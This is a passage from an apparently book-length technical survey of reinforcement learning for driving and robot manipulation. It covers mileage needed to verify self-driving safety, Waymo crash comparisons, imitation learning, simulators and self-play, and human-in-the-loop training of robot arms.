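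With their discount factor of 0.99, 68% of the value of driving on remains after a typical recovery of 38 steps. On a real track, a tenth-size car trained this way averaged 2.0 m/s, against 1.4 m/s with the usual formula, though the researchers trained each version only once. The correction would have made no practical difference to the Twizy, because its resets took about 100 steps and, with a discount factor of 0.9, less than 0.003% of the later value would have remained.

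### A billion simulated samples and none from the road

Full-size vehicles can now also follow a road without first practising on it. *MILER* (2026) describes a policy trained on a billion simulated samples, which took 68 hours on one graphics processor. A real car collecting ten samples a second would need more than three years of continuous driving to gather that many. The policy then drove two different vehicles three times each around a 3-kilometre track, one of them on a rainy evening, and nobody had to intervene.

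## Driving in traffic: rare accidents, logged human driving and simulators made from logs

Wayve's electric car learned to follow a lane in minutes because it made a mistake every few metres. It drove on a quiet private road, with a safety driver ready to take over. In traffic, random steering would endanger other people. A policy good enough for public roads also makes serious mistakes so rarely that learning from them alone would take years. Researchers therefore train driving policies mostly on recordings of human driving and in simulators. Because accidents are rare, it is also hard to prove that a finished policy is safe.

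### How many miles without a death show that a car is safe

Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash in every mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record is good evidence that the rate is below *p* if a car with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of such a record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

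The 3 appears because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Conversely, after *n* miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The limit on the violation rate in the Chinese server rooms came from the same rule.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles of driving. Treating each death as a separate failure, a car would need

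$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death to show that it is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A car that is only slightly safer than human drivers would probably fail this test. A car whose true death rate equalled the human rate would have a 5% chance of finishing without a death, and a car with half that rate would have a 22% chance. To have an 80% chance of passing, a car would need a death rate about one-thirteenth of the human rate. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

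More precise questions take even longer to answer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to estimate a car's death rate to within 20%, if that rate is close to the human one. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need 500 years to drive.

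### Waymo's 271 million driverless miles

Waymo, whose cars carry passengers in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. This is nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it does not settle the question about deaths, because their calculation assumes a record with no deaths and Waymo's published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, one would expect about three deaths over this distance, too few to measure an improvement with any precision.

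The distance is long enough to compare more common kinds of crash. Waymo's figures imply roughly these numbers:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference, even with only three crashes observed. The true rate of serious crashes is probably between 1 and 15% of the human rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

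Such comparisons depend on how researchers count crashes. Waymo must report even minor contact, while an estimated 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported to the police. Waymo corrects the human injury rate for this underreporting and adjusts the human figures to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human figures leave out freeways, so the comparisons do not cover how safe the cars are on them.

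The rule of three also assumes that the car stays the same. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles come from versions no longer in use. If earlier versions' miles didn't count, 20 million miles without a death in a new version would show only that its rate was below 15 deaths per 100 million miles, almost 14 times the human rate.

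Developers have some reason to think a self-driving car is safe before they test it on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's message to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that nobody would build such a car without many precautions, so the useful question is how much test driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Suppose that design reviews and other tests justify 90% confidence that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and leave a 10% chance that it is twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that it is twice the human rate falls to 1.4%. By itself, the same record would not even show that the car was as safe as a human driver. But the 1.4% figure depends on whether the original 90% was justified.

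Waymo similarly uses the crash figures to check past performance, and it decides whether to release new software using a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Learning takes different miles

A policy may need far fewer miles to learn than the 275 million needed to verify it. It can learn from human examples or simulated collisions to leave room for a cyclist, without hitting anyone. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study by Waymo and Google, trained driving policies on a little over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, less than a thousandth of the verification distance.

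Learning only from real crashes would be very slow and would injure people. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, collecting 100 examples would take 27 million miles. At Waymo's own rate, it would take about 150 million.

Learning and verification interfere with each other because verification needs a fixed policy and every round of learning produces a new one. Miles driven with the old policy still count as evidence that the new one is safe only if its developers can show that the update did not reduce safety.

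### What recordings of human driving leave out

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to choose the action that a human chose in the same situation. It needs no reward, and ordinary driving supplies plenty of examples. Lu and colleagues had 6.4 million training segments of ten seconds each, recorded 15 times a second. If the segments do not overlap, they contain about 960 million samples.

Very few of those samples show danger. At San Francisco's human crash rate, 100,000 miles would include less than one injury crash. Near-crashes are more common but still scarce, and the human's reaction isn't always the best one to copy. The recordings also show only what happened after the action the driver took. If a driver braked for a pedestrian, no recording shows the result of braking half a second later.

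Copying human drivers can also let small errors grow. If the policy drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb, it has few examples of how to return to the middle of the lane, because human drivers are seldom in that position. Its next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, which can take the car further from familiar situations. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Drive with Predictive Individual World Model*, attribute this *compounding error* to the mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it drives.

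A simple calculation shows how fast the errors can grow. Let ε be the chance of a wrong action at each step in a familiar situation, and let a drive last *T* steps. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first error, so an error at step *t* leads to T − t + 1 wrong steps. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

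If the policy recovered at once from each error, the expected number of wrong steps would be only εT. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a policy on a ten-second drive of 150 steps would make an average of 0.15 wrong steps if it recovered immediately and about 11 in the worst case. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first number and roughly quadruples the second. The bound on a simulator's error grows with the square of the horizon for much the same reason.

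Errors do less harm on most real drives, because a slightly misplaced car can usually return to its lane. But the calculation shows why a policy can match human actions very closely on recorded data and still drive badly. One remedy is to let the policy drive during training, so that it learns from the results of its own errors. This *closed-loop* training would be dangerous on public roads, so it usually takes place in a simulator.

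### Adding a penalty for collisions

Lu and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning in a simulator. Their policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The first term is the reward the policy earns by driving in the simulator. The second is high when the policy assigns a high probability to the human's action *a* in the log D. TD3+BC also combines a reward term with one that keeps the policy near the logs, but here the policy tries its own actions and observes their simulated results. Both terms guide the policy in familiar situations, but it relies mostly on the reward in situations that the logs barely cover.

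Because the human examples already teach ordinary driving, the reward can be very simple:

$$r = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\ 0) + \text{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\ -2,\ 0)$$

Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the edge of the road, negative while the car is on the road. The clip keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car on the road receives zero if it is more than a metre from the edge and from every other vehicle. The penalty is 1 for touching another vehicle, 1 for reaching the edge of the road, and 2 for going a metre beyond it. The penalty starts before a collision, which gives the policy an early signal. In tests, this worked better than penalising only actual failures.

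The simulator started each run from a recorded scene and replayed the recorded movements of all other road users. To find difficult scenes, the researchers trained a classifier on about 86,000 labelled examples to predict which segments would lead to a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's existing planning programs drove them. They then trained each method on the most difficult 10% of segments. The table shows the percentage of test segments in which the car collided or left the road:

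| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments | Progress compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in the simulator and learns to behave in ways that are hard to distinguish from a human's. On the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 40% less often than reinforcement learning alone. Over all segments, closed-loop imitation did slightly better, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. The combined method's car also covered less distance, which gave it fewer chances to hit something. Adding a small reward for progress made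 it drive considerably further with little loss of safety.

The reward also reduced the need for data. When Lu and colleagues trained the combined method on only the hardest 1%, about 40,000 segments, it failed on 3.6% of the hardest test scenes. Copying actions from all 6.4 million segments led to failures on 9.7% of those scenes. The smaller set had a much higher share of difficult situations, which explains part of the difference. But copying from that set still led to failures on 7.7% of the scenes, so the reward helped too. The combined method trained on the smaller set again made slower progress, covering about 75% of the human's distance.

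These failure rates are a poor guide to the safety of Waymo's cars. A failure in 2.8% of ten-second segments would mean one about every six minutes, whereas Waymo's driverless cars have an injury crash about once in 1.5 million miles. The study compares training methods and does not evaluate the complete system on the road, and the simulator itself causes some of the failures.

### Replayed, rule-based and learned traffic

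Replayed traffic looks realistic because real people produced it, but it cannot react. If the learned policy brakes where the human did not, the recorded car behind will drive into it. Lu and colleagues limited the problem by using ten-second segments and keeping the policy close to the human's behaviour. Still, 15 of the 40 failures they examined for the combined method were collisions in which a replayed road user hit the car because the car had departed from the recording, compared with six of 40 for closed-loop imitation. The combined method's advantage in avoiding its own mistakes may therefore be larger than the table shows, although some of the 15 collisions may still have been caused by bad driving, such as stopping where no driver behind would expect it.

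Other simulators use rules to make traffic react. A common one, the *intelligent driver model*, calculates a following car's acceleration as

$$a = a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

where *v* is its speed, $v_0$ its preferred speed and *s* the gap to the car in front. The desired gap $s^*$ grows with speed and with how fast the car is closing on the one ahead. Suppose both cars drive at 10 m/s, with a preferred speed of 12.5 m/s, a desired gap of 25 metres and a maximum acceleration of 0.5 m/s². At a gap of 50 metres the follower speeds up by 0.17 m/s² and at 25 metres it slows by 0.20 m/s². These simulated drivers respond to the learned policy, but they never look at a phone, misread a signal or wave someone through.

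A learned model can capture more varied behaviour from recordings. Gao and colleagues gave each vehicle its own state in a neural network and trained the network to predict where each would go, based on the vehicles around it. They then trained a policy in this predicted traffic to control only the car's speed along a fixed route. On hundreds of scenes built from real driving data, its success rate was almost 19% higher than that of DreamerV3, a leading general method that learns a single model of the whole scene. The tests were run in another simulator, so they show that the learned traffic model reduces the number of samples needed, but not that it predicts real drivers accurately.

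All of these simulators represent traffic as positions and speeds, as if another program had already found the vehicles and pedestrians in the camera images. A policy can therefore practise avoiding a pedestrian but not detecting one in heavy rain. Training the whole system also requires simulating the camera images and laser measurements the car would receive from each new position. A generative model can produce these from recorded drives, but its errors add to those of the traffic model. For example, if it draws pedestrians too clearly at night, the policy will seem safer at night than it is.

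### Learning to drive among copies of itself

In *self-play*, every car in the simulator uses the same policy, or a recent version of it, so the other cars improve as the learner does. Self-play needs maps but no recordings of human driving. The best-known example is Gigaflow, the simulator used in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). According to *SPACeR* (2025), Gigaflow shows that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving policies.

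*SPACeR* also identifies drift away from human behaviour as the main obstacle to using such policies on real roads. For example, when two cars meet at a gap wide enough for only one, they avoid a crash if every car follows the rule "the car going uphill goes first", but the opposite rule works equally well. Self-play may settle on either, because both earn the same reward. If a car learns the rule that human drivers don't use, it will go when a human driver expects it to wait, and more practice against copies of itself will not correct this.

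A small amount of human driving can provide the missing information. *SPACeR* trains a large model on recorded traffic and uses it during self-play to reward the policy for behaving as people would. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses as little as 30 minutes of recordings. With self-play on only 100 maps, those 30 minutes reduced the rate of at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8% in tests against rule-based traffic. Three hours of recordings helped less, reducing the rate to 21.8%.

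The variety of roads mattered even more. Without any human data, the collision rate fell from 42.8% with 10 maps to 5.8% with 1,000 and 3.2% with 10,000. It was 3.8% with 50,000, so the benefit had levelled off. Maps are far cheaper to collect than crash data, so it makes sense for a developer to collect more of them. But a car that avoids collisions with simulated drivers may still behave in ways that real drivers can't predict.

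### Does driving lack an accurate simulator?

Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* that accurate models of complex traffic are hard to obtain. Self-play seems to contradict this, since policies trained by self-play drive very well in simulation without any model fitted to real traffic.

Some parts of driving are easier to simulate accurately than others. A few equations predict well how a car responds to steering and braking at ordinary city speeds, and detailed maps describe the road. This is enough for a policy to learn to stay on the road, as the one in *MILER* did, and to keep clear of moving objects. Predicting what people will do is much harder, especially when they are responding to unusual actions by the car.

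A simulator can also be good enough for training without being good enough for verification. A training simulator may exaggerate how often pedestrians step into the road, since the extra practice could make the policy safer. A simulator used to estimate the death rate has to get that frequency right, as well as how drivers react and how badly each collision injures people. Checking its estimate directly would take the same hundreds of millions of real miles that the simulator was meant to replace. Developers can check its predictions of near misses and minor crashes much sooner, but they must then assume that its errors for fatal crashes are no worse.

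### Sorting takeovers by cause

Engineers call it a *disengagement* when a safety driver takes over from an automated car. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated vehicles in the US have reached an average of 47,000 km between disengagements. At that rate, a million kilometres produces only about 21, so each one is worth studying closely. But some are unrelated to the policy. On the Wayve car, the safety driver removed such cases with the undo command.

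Zhou and colleagues tried to automate this. They examined 2,843 disengagements of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt representative cases in CARLA, a public driving simulator. Their method works as follows:

1. A neural network learns from the policy's earlier training how other road users usually move.
2. For each road user near the car before a takeover, the network generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead.
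3. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01% under those predictions, the method marks the movement as unfamiliar to the policy.
4. The earliest unfamiliar movement before the takeover counts as its cause. If there is none, the method discards the case.
5. The policy practises in a simulation of the case. In some runs the road user repeats the unusual movement, and in others it behaves normally.

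The normal runs in the last step keep the policy from becoming too cautious. If every simulated cyclist rushed into the junction, the policy could avoid collisions by stopping for all of them.

The researchers tested two situations, a cyclist or pedestrian rushing across the road and a car cutting in sharply. For each, they rebuilt 100 cases and trained on fewer than 5% of them:

| Training method | Rushing cyclist or pedestrian: passed / collided | Car cutting in: passed / collided |
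|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recording | 55% / 45% | 58% / 42% |
| Starting from a random moment | 49% / 12% | 50% / 35% |
| Starting from the identified cause | 82% / 0% | 81% / 6% |

In the remaining runs, the car got stuck. The moment at which training started made a large difference. When it started at the takeover, the policy hardly improved, because the mistake had usually happened by then. Starting as early as possible wasn't best either. When the recording was replayed without changes, the policy learned a response to one particular sequence of movements, and that response often failed when the details differed.

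The evidence for sorting real takeovers is weaker. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the method would discard irrelevant takeovers by treating each of 2,400 moments from normal driving as if a driver had taken over for no reason. The method found no cause in 92.5% of them. Ignoring objects more than 20 metres away raised this to 99.7%. Real drivers probably take over more often in busy or confusing traffic, where an irrelevant takeover is harder to recognise. The method also cannot find a mistake that the policy made in an ordinary situation, because it detects only unusual behaviour by others. All the improvements were measured in simulation.

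### Starting from an imperfect driver

Learning can also start from an existing controller that drives safely but not very well. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a simulated car is stuck on a highway behind one slow vehicle and beside another. To escape, it has to slow down, move into the gap behind the neighbouring vehicle and then overtake. The first steps reduce its reward, so a learner that explores at random is unlikely to complete the manoeuvre.

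Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, never escaped. Its discount factor of 0.8 may partly explain this. At two steps a second, a reward ten seconds away is discounted to about 1% of its value, so the advantage of overtaking would have counted for almost nothing when the car had to slow down.

Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple rule-based controller that always escaped but drove cautiously. They used it in two ways:

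- They recorded 200 drives by the controller, with a bonus added to the reward for each of its actions. At first these drives supplied 60% of the training samples, and their share fell to zero over 1,000 episodes.
- They penalised the learner for departing from the controller's choices and relaxed the penalty as training went on.

The resulting policy escaped every time without a collision and earned an average reward of 44.9, compared with 24.7 for the controller. A policy trained with the penalty alone never escaped, while one trained with the recorded drives alone escaped but collided in 5% of tests. Conservative Q-learning, trained only on the controller's drives, also failed to escape, even though all of those drives included a successful escape.

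The result supports using an old controller to show a learner where to explore and then letting the learner improve by practice. But it comes from a single scene, with the same settings for training and testing and no cars approaching from behind. In real traffic, the manoeuvre would also depend on whether the driver behind noticed the car slowing down.

### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles without a driver, but they still encounter situations they handle badly. Waymo opened freeway trips to Californian passengers in November 2025, when its cars had already been driving themselves on freeways for years. In May 2026, incidents at construction zones led to a restriction, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. It made changes and began gradually resuming the service in late July.

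Sataua reports that on November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company again paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

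Construction closures are common, but their layouts vary, and cones or police cars can override the lane markings that a car normally follows. The changes made after May evidently did not cover enough of this variety. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so its crash counts do not include them. California will keep the restriction until the company shows that its cars can recognise and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

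## Robot arms that learn on hardware from demonstrations and corrections

A robot arm at a workbench can fail hundreds of times in a morning without hurting anyone, so it can learn from its own mistakes much sooner than a car in traffic. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained arms to insert memory cards, assemble a shelf and fit a timing belt. Most tasks took one to two and a half hours of practice. People first demonstrated each task, and on most tasks they also corrected the arm as it practised. Newer systems need less practice, but they start from models trained on far more human demonstrations.

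### Parts that bend, slip and jam

Assembly tasks are hard to simulate because small physical details often decide whether they succeed. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes several examples from the Berkeley experiments. Slightly too much force tilts a memory card in the gripper, and too little leaves it loose in the slot. A timing belt changes shape unpredictably as two arms stretch it over its pulleys. In another task, the arm uses a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower. A simulator would have to predict how the whip bends in the air and how the blocks rub against each other.

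Contact also multiplies the number of possible outcomes. If a part can stick, slide or come free at each step, ten steps allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. Methods that plan these sequences explicitly soon become too slow, and they need accurate measurements of where every part is.

Practising with the real parts avoids this modelling, and trials are quick. Most attempts in the Berkeley experiments lasted at most 10 to 20 seconds, after which a scripted motion or a person put the parts back. The policy acted ten times a second, so it collected 288 samples in 29 seconds. A cooling plant with five-minute steps needs a full day to collect that many.

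The arm also has to explore without crushing a circuit board. For tasks that involve contact, its low-level controller acts like a spring and damper that pull the hand towards a target position. The controller limits the distance between hand and target to Δ, which keeps the force below

$$F_{\max} = k_p\,\Delta + 2\,k_d\,\Delta f$$

where $k_p$ is the stiffness of the spring, $k_d$ is the strength of the damper and *f* is the number of control updates per second. The damper responds to how fast the distance changes, and in one update it can change by at most 2Δ, from −Δ to Δ. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 5 mm, the spring pulls with at most 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Without the limit, a target 10 cm beyond the board would produce 200 newtons. A softer spring would also be safer, but it would make the arm less accurate.

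### Half old data, half new trials

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) presents RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), a method that trains a policy on both logged data and new data the policy collects. Training only on logs gives no way to detect which value estimates are too high, and a policy that starts without data may never complete the task by chance, so it never receives a reward. RLPD makes a few changes to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored samples.

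RLPD takes half of every training batch from the earlier data and half from the new trials. Suppose 20 demonstrations contain 1,600 samples and the arm has since collected 30,000 more. If the program drew every sample with equal probability, only 5% of each batch would come from the demonstrations. With equal halves, it uses each demonstrated sample about 19 times as often as each new one. When the earlier data is much larger than the new data, the same rule ensures that half of each batch still comes from the new trials. In tests, the exact share mattered little, and half was the best compromise between speed and stability.

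The method also updates its networks many times for each new sample. This extracts more from scarce data but can make a value network fit chance patterns, so RLPD trains ten of them. The target for each update is

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i\in Z} Q_i(s', a')$$

where *Z* is a random choice of one or two of the ten networks and *a′* is the action the current policy would take next.

Finally, RLPD limits how far the value estimates can rise for untried actions. An ordinary network tends to continue a trend in a straight line. If the estimated chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as the pushing force grows from 1 to 2 newtons, the network may predict 4.1 at 10 newtons, although no chance can exceed 1. *Layer normalisation* rescales the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, ψ, to a fixed length, taken here as 1. The value is a weighted sum of those outputs after any negative ones are set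 to zero, so

$$|Q(s,a)| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert \psi(s,a)\rVert \le \lVert w\rVert$$

where *w* contains the weights of the sum. The estimate at 10 newtons can still be wrong, but it is unlikely to be far above the values in the data, and a trial can correct it. Unlike the penalties in offline learning, this limit does not discourage the policy from trying new actions.

Ball and colleagues found that RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods on 21 simulated tasks. Several of those methods performed better at first because they had trained on previously collected data, but RLPD caught up after roughly 10,000 new samples, or 17 minutes at ten a second. In the hardest test, on three tasks for a simulated hand, the earlier data consisted of only 22 human demonstrations. RLPD did better than earlier methods that had 500 recordings, but a version without layer normalisation made no progress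 on any of the three tasks.

RLPD begins practice with an untrained policy, which is acceptable for an arm that loses a few seconds to each early failure.

### Why practice can make a good policy worse

A policy that has learned well from logs can get worse when live practice begins. Suppose a cautious offline method assigns a value of 0.3 to a way of inserting a plug that actually succeeds 70% of the time. The arm then tries a clumsier way that succeeds 40% of the time. These trials raise the clumsier way's estimated value to 0.4, so the policy switches to it. The policy recovers only after further trials correct the first estimate too. Overestimates do similar damage by drawing the policy towards untried actions that are actually poor.

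RLPD avoids the problem by skipping offline training. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, keep a good starting policy and protect it in two ways. The arm first repeats the task under the old policy, which gives the value function measured results to learn from before anything changes. Training then minimises

$$-Q(s,a) + \beta\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2$$

where *ã* is the action the old policy proposes and β sets the penalty for departing from it. TD3+BC makes the same trade-off with logged actions, but here new trials keep correcting Q.

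Removing the penalty hurt performance more than any other change the researchers tested. In another version, the new policy no longer received the old policy's proposal as an input. It eventually did just as well at plugging in a network cable, but it drifted early on and failed more often during training.

### A person who corrects the arm

Luo, Xu and colleagues added human help to RLPD in a system called HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning). Its predecessor, described in *SERL* (2024), used demonstrations but no corrections. For most tasks, training goes as follows:

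1. An operator moves the arm by remote control and records about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A neural network learns to tell them apart and later supplies the reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The arm practises. When it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse and then hands control back.
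4. The program stores each correction with both the demonstrations and the new trials, and the arm's own actions only with the trials.

When the operator takes over, the attempt continues and the operator's actions become examples, whereas a takeover on Wayve's car ended the episode. Short corrections work best. If the operator keeps taking over early and finishing the task, the program learns that the positions before the takeover lead to success, although the policy could not have succeeded from them alone. Overestimating the chance of success in this way can make training unstable.

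After training, every policy succeeded in all 100 of its test attempts, on 12 tasks. The table compares some of them with policies that only imitated people:

| Task | New samples | Training time | Success with imitation alone | Seconds per attempt: imitation / HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 32,000 | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 / 4.8 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 50,000 | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 / 6.7 |
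| Clipping a cable in place | 28,000 | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 / 4.2 |
| Fitting a shelf's top panel | 18,000 | 1 h | 35% | 8.9 / 2.4 |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 36,000 | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 / 8.8 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 108,000 | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 / 7.2 |
| Whipping out a Jenga block | 10,000 | 1.25 h | 8% | – |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 25,000 | 1 h | 46% | 3.9 / 3.8 |

Across all tasks, imitation succeeded about half the time and took 9.6 seconds on average, against 5.4 for HIL-SERL. Extra human data does not explain the difference, because on most tasks the imitating policy had the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of corrections. HIL-SERL's discount factor rewards speed. At 0.97 per step, success after 4.8 seconds is worth 0.23 at the start of the attempt, and success after 8.3 seconds only 0.08. Imitation training does not reward finishing faster than the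 operator.

Reinforcement learning also gave the arm practice in recovering from its own errors. As the arm learned to insert a memory card, its movements gradually converged on the slot from many starting positions, while the imitating policy's movements were more scattered. The trained arms recovered even when a researcher moved the circuit board or forced a gripper open.

Corrections mattered most on the difficult tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the system succeeded in 48% of attempts with the memory card and in none with the dashboard panel, but it still flipped the object every time. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed at all three tasks.

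The tests covered a narrow range of conditions. Starting positions varied by a few centimetres in most tasks and not at all in others. A hundred successes in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%, so a factory making 1,000 units a day could still have about 30 failures a day.

### A large model that learns from its own attempts

HIL-SERL trains a new small policy for every task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence instead starts from a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a model, first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with many kinds of robot, can improve through practice.

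The method, called RECAP, works in rounds. The robot attempts a task, an expert sometimes corrects it, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. A value function then learns from the recorded outcomes to predict the negative of the number of steps left until success. The *advantage* of an action compares actual progress with that prediction:

$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

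The reward is −1 per step and *N* is 50 steps, or one second. If the value function predicts that 600 steps remain, and 50 steps later predicts that 530 remain, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. The advantage is therefore −50 − 530 + 600 = 20.

The program marks an action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold or if it is a human correction, and as negative otherwise. It then retrains the model to imitate all the data, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot works, this input is always "positive", so the model produces the kind of action that was marked positive in training. Like the method used in the Trane buildings, this one trains on measured outcomes and deploys an improved policy after each batch, but its network is far larger.

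RECAP more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with the same model after task demonstrations but before practice. Failures fell by about half. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Success rates exceeded 90% on every main task except the varied laundry.

The improvement was not always steady. In box assembly, successes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting rate after the second. Each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 attempts with corrections. The researchers restart training from the original pretrained model each round, using all the data collected for the task, because this prevents gradual drift.

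RECAP can also remove a particular mistake. A robot that had often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of RECAP. Amin and colleagues present this as learning without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so it's unclear how much the robot learned without them.

### Faster practice in 2026

Retraining a model with billions of parameters is slow, so *RL Token* leaves the large model unchanged during practice. It compresses the model's internal description of the scene into a short list of numbers, which small networks use to adjust the movements the model proposes. These networks practise only the most delicate part of the task. Success on the hardest part of installing a screw rose from 20% to 65%. Half of the trained robot's attempts at plugging in a network cable were faster than every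 human demonstration.

The small networks output ten movements at a time. At 50 movements a second, a ten-second task involves 50 decisions instead of 500, so training has to propagate the final reward back through fewer steps. HIL-SERL outputs one movement at a time, and it failed to learn the cable task at 50 movements a second.

The strongest result comes from Stanford, where *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 successes in 30 attempts on each of eight tasks, including striking a pool ball into a pocket and putting a flower in a bottle. Practice took an average of 19.1 minutes per task, ranging from 14 to 35. After copying demonstrations but before practice, the same model averaged 20.5 successes in 30 attempts.

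Their system asks a large model for several candidate actions $a_i$, and a small network proposes a limited change $\hat a_i$ to each. The arm then carries out

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a\,\in\,\{a_i,\ a_i+\hat a_i\}} Q(s,a)$$

Limiting the changes keeps the arm close to sensible behaviour, and the original candidates remain available if no change looks better. The large model continues to learn by imitation during practice, and an operator supplies corrections.

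Dong and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on four tasks, with starting positions that varied much more than in the Berkeley experiments, and it averaged only 5.5 successes in 30 attempts. With extra practice, it reached 27 of 30 at picking up a cube but only 13 of 30 at the pool shot. The pretrained model probably helped most here, because it could already recognise the objects in many positions. Still, 30 successes in a row on a single task rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

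*BEE* (2026) makes better use of corrections by accounting for how consistent they are in each direction of movement. An operator might always move a plug to the same sideways position but approach from different heights. The method predicts both the correction and its consistency, then keeps the policy close to the human's corrections only in the directions where they agree. It succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average over three real tasks and a simulated one, compared with 57.5% for the *RL Token* method with the same amount of practice data.

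Both HIL-SERL and the *RL Token* method did much worse in other researchers' comparisons than in their developers' own tests. The tasks and the amount of practice differed, so the original results may be sound. But a factory with a new task should not expect to reproduce the published success rates on its first try.

Large models also react slowly, which is a problem when objects move. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) extends the Stanford system to account for the model's computing time and tests it on tasks such as balancing a ball and kicking in table soccer.

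### Predictive models learned on the robot

A robot can also fit a predictive model to its own data and derive its policy from the model, an approach *Learning More With Less* (2025) calls *model-based*. Google's server-floor controller did this with a linear model, but a robot that relies on camera images needs a more flexible one.

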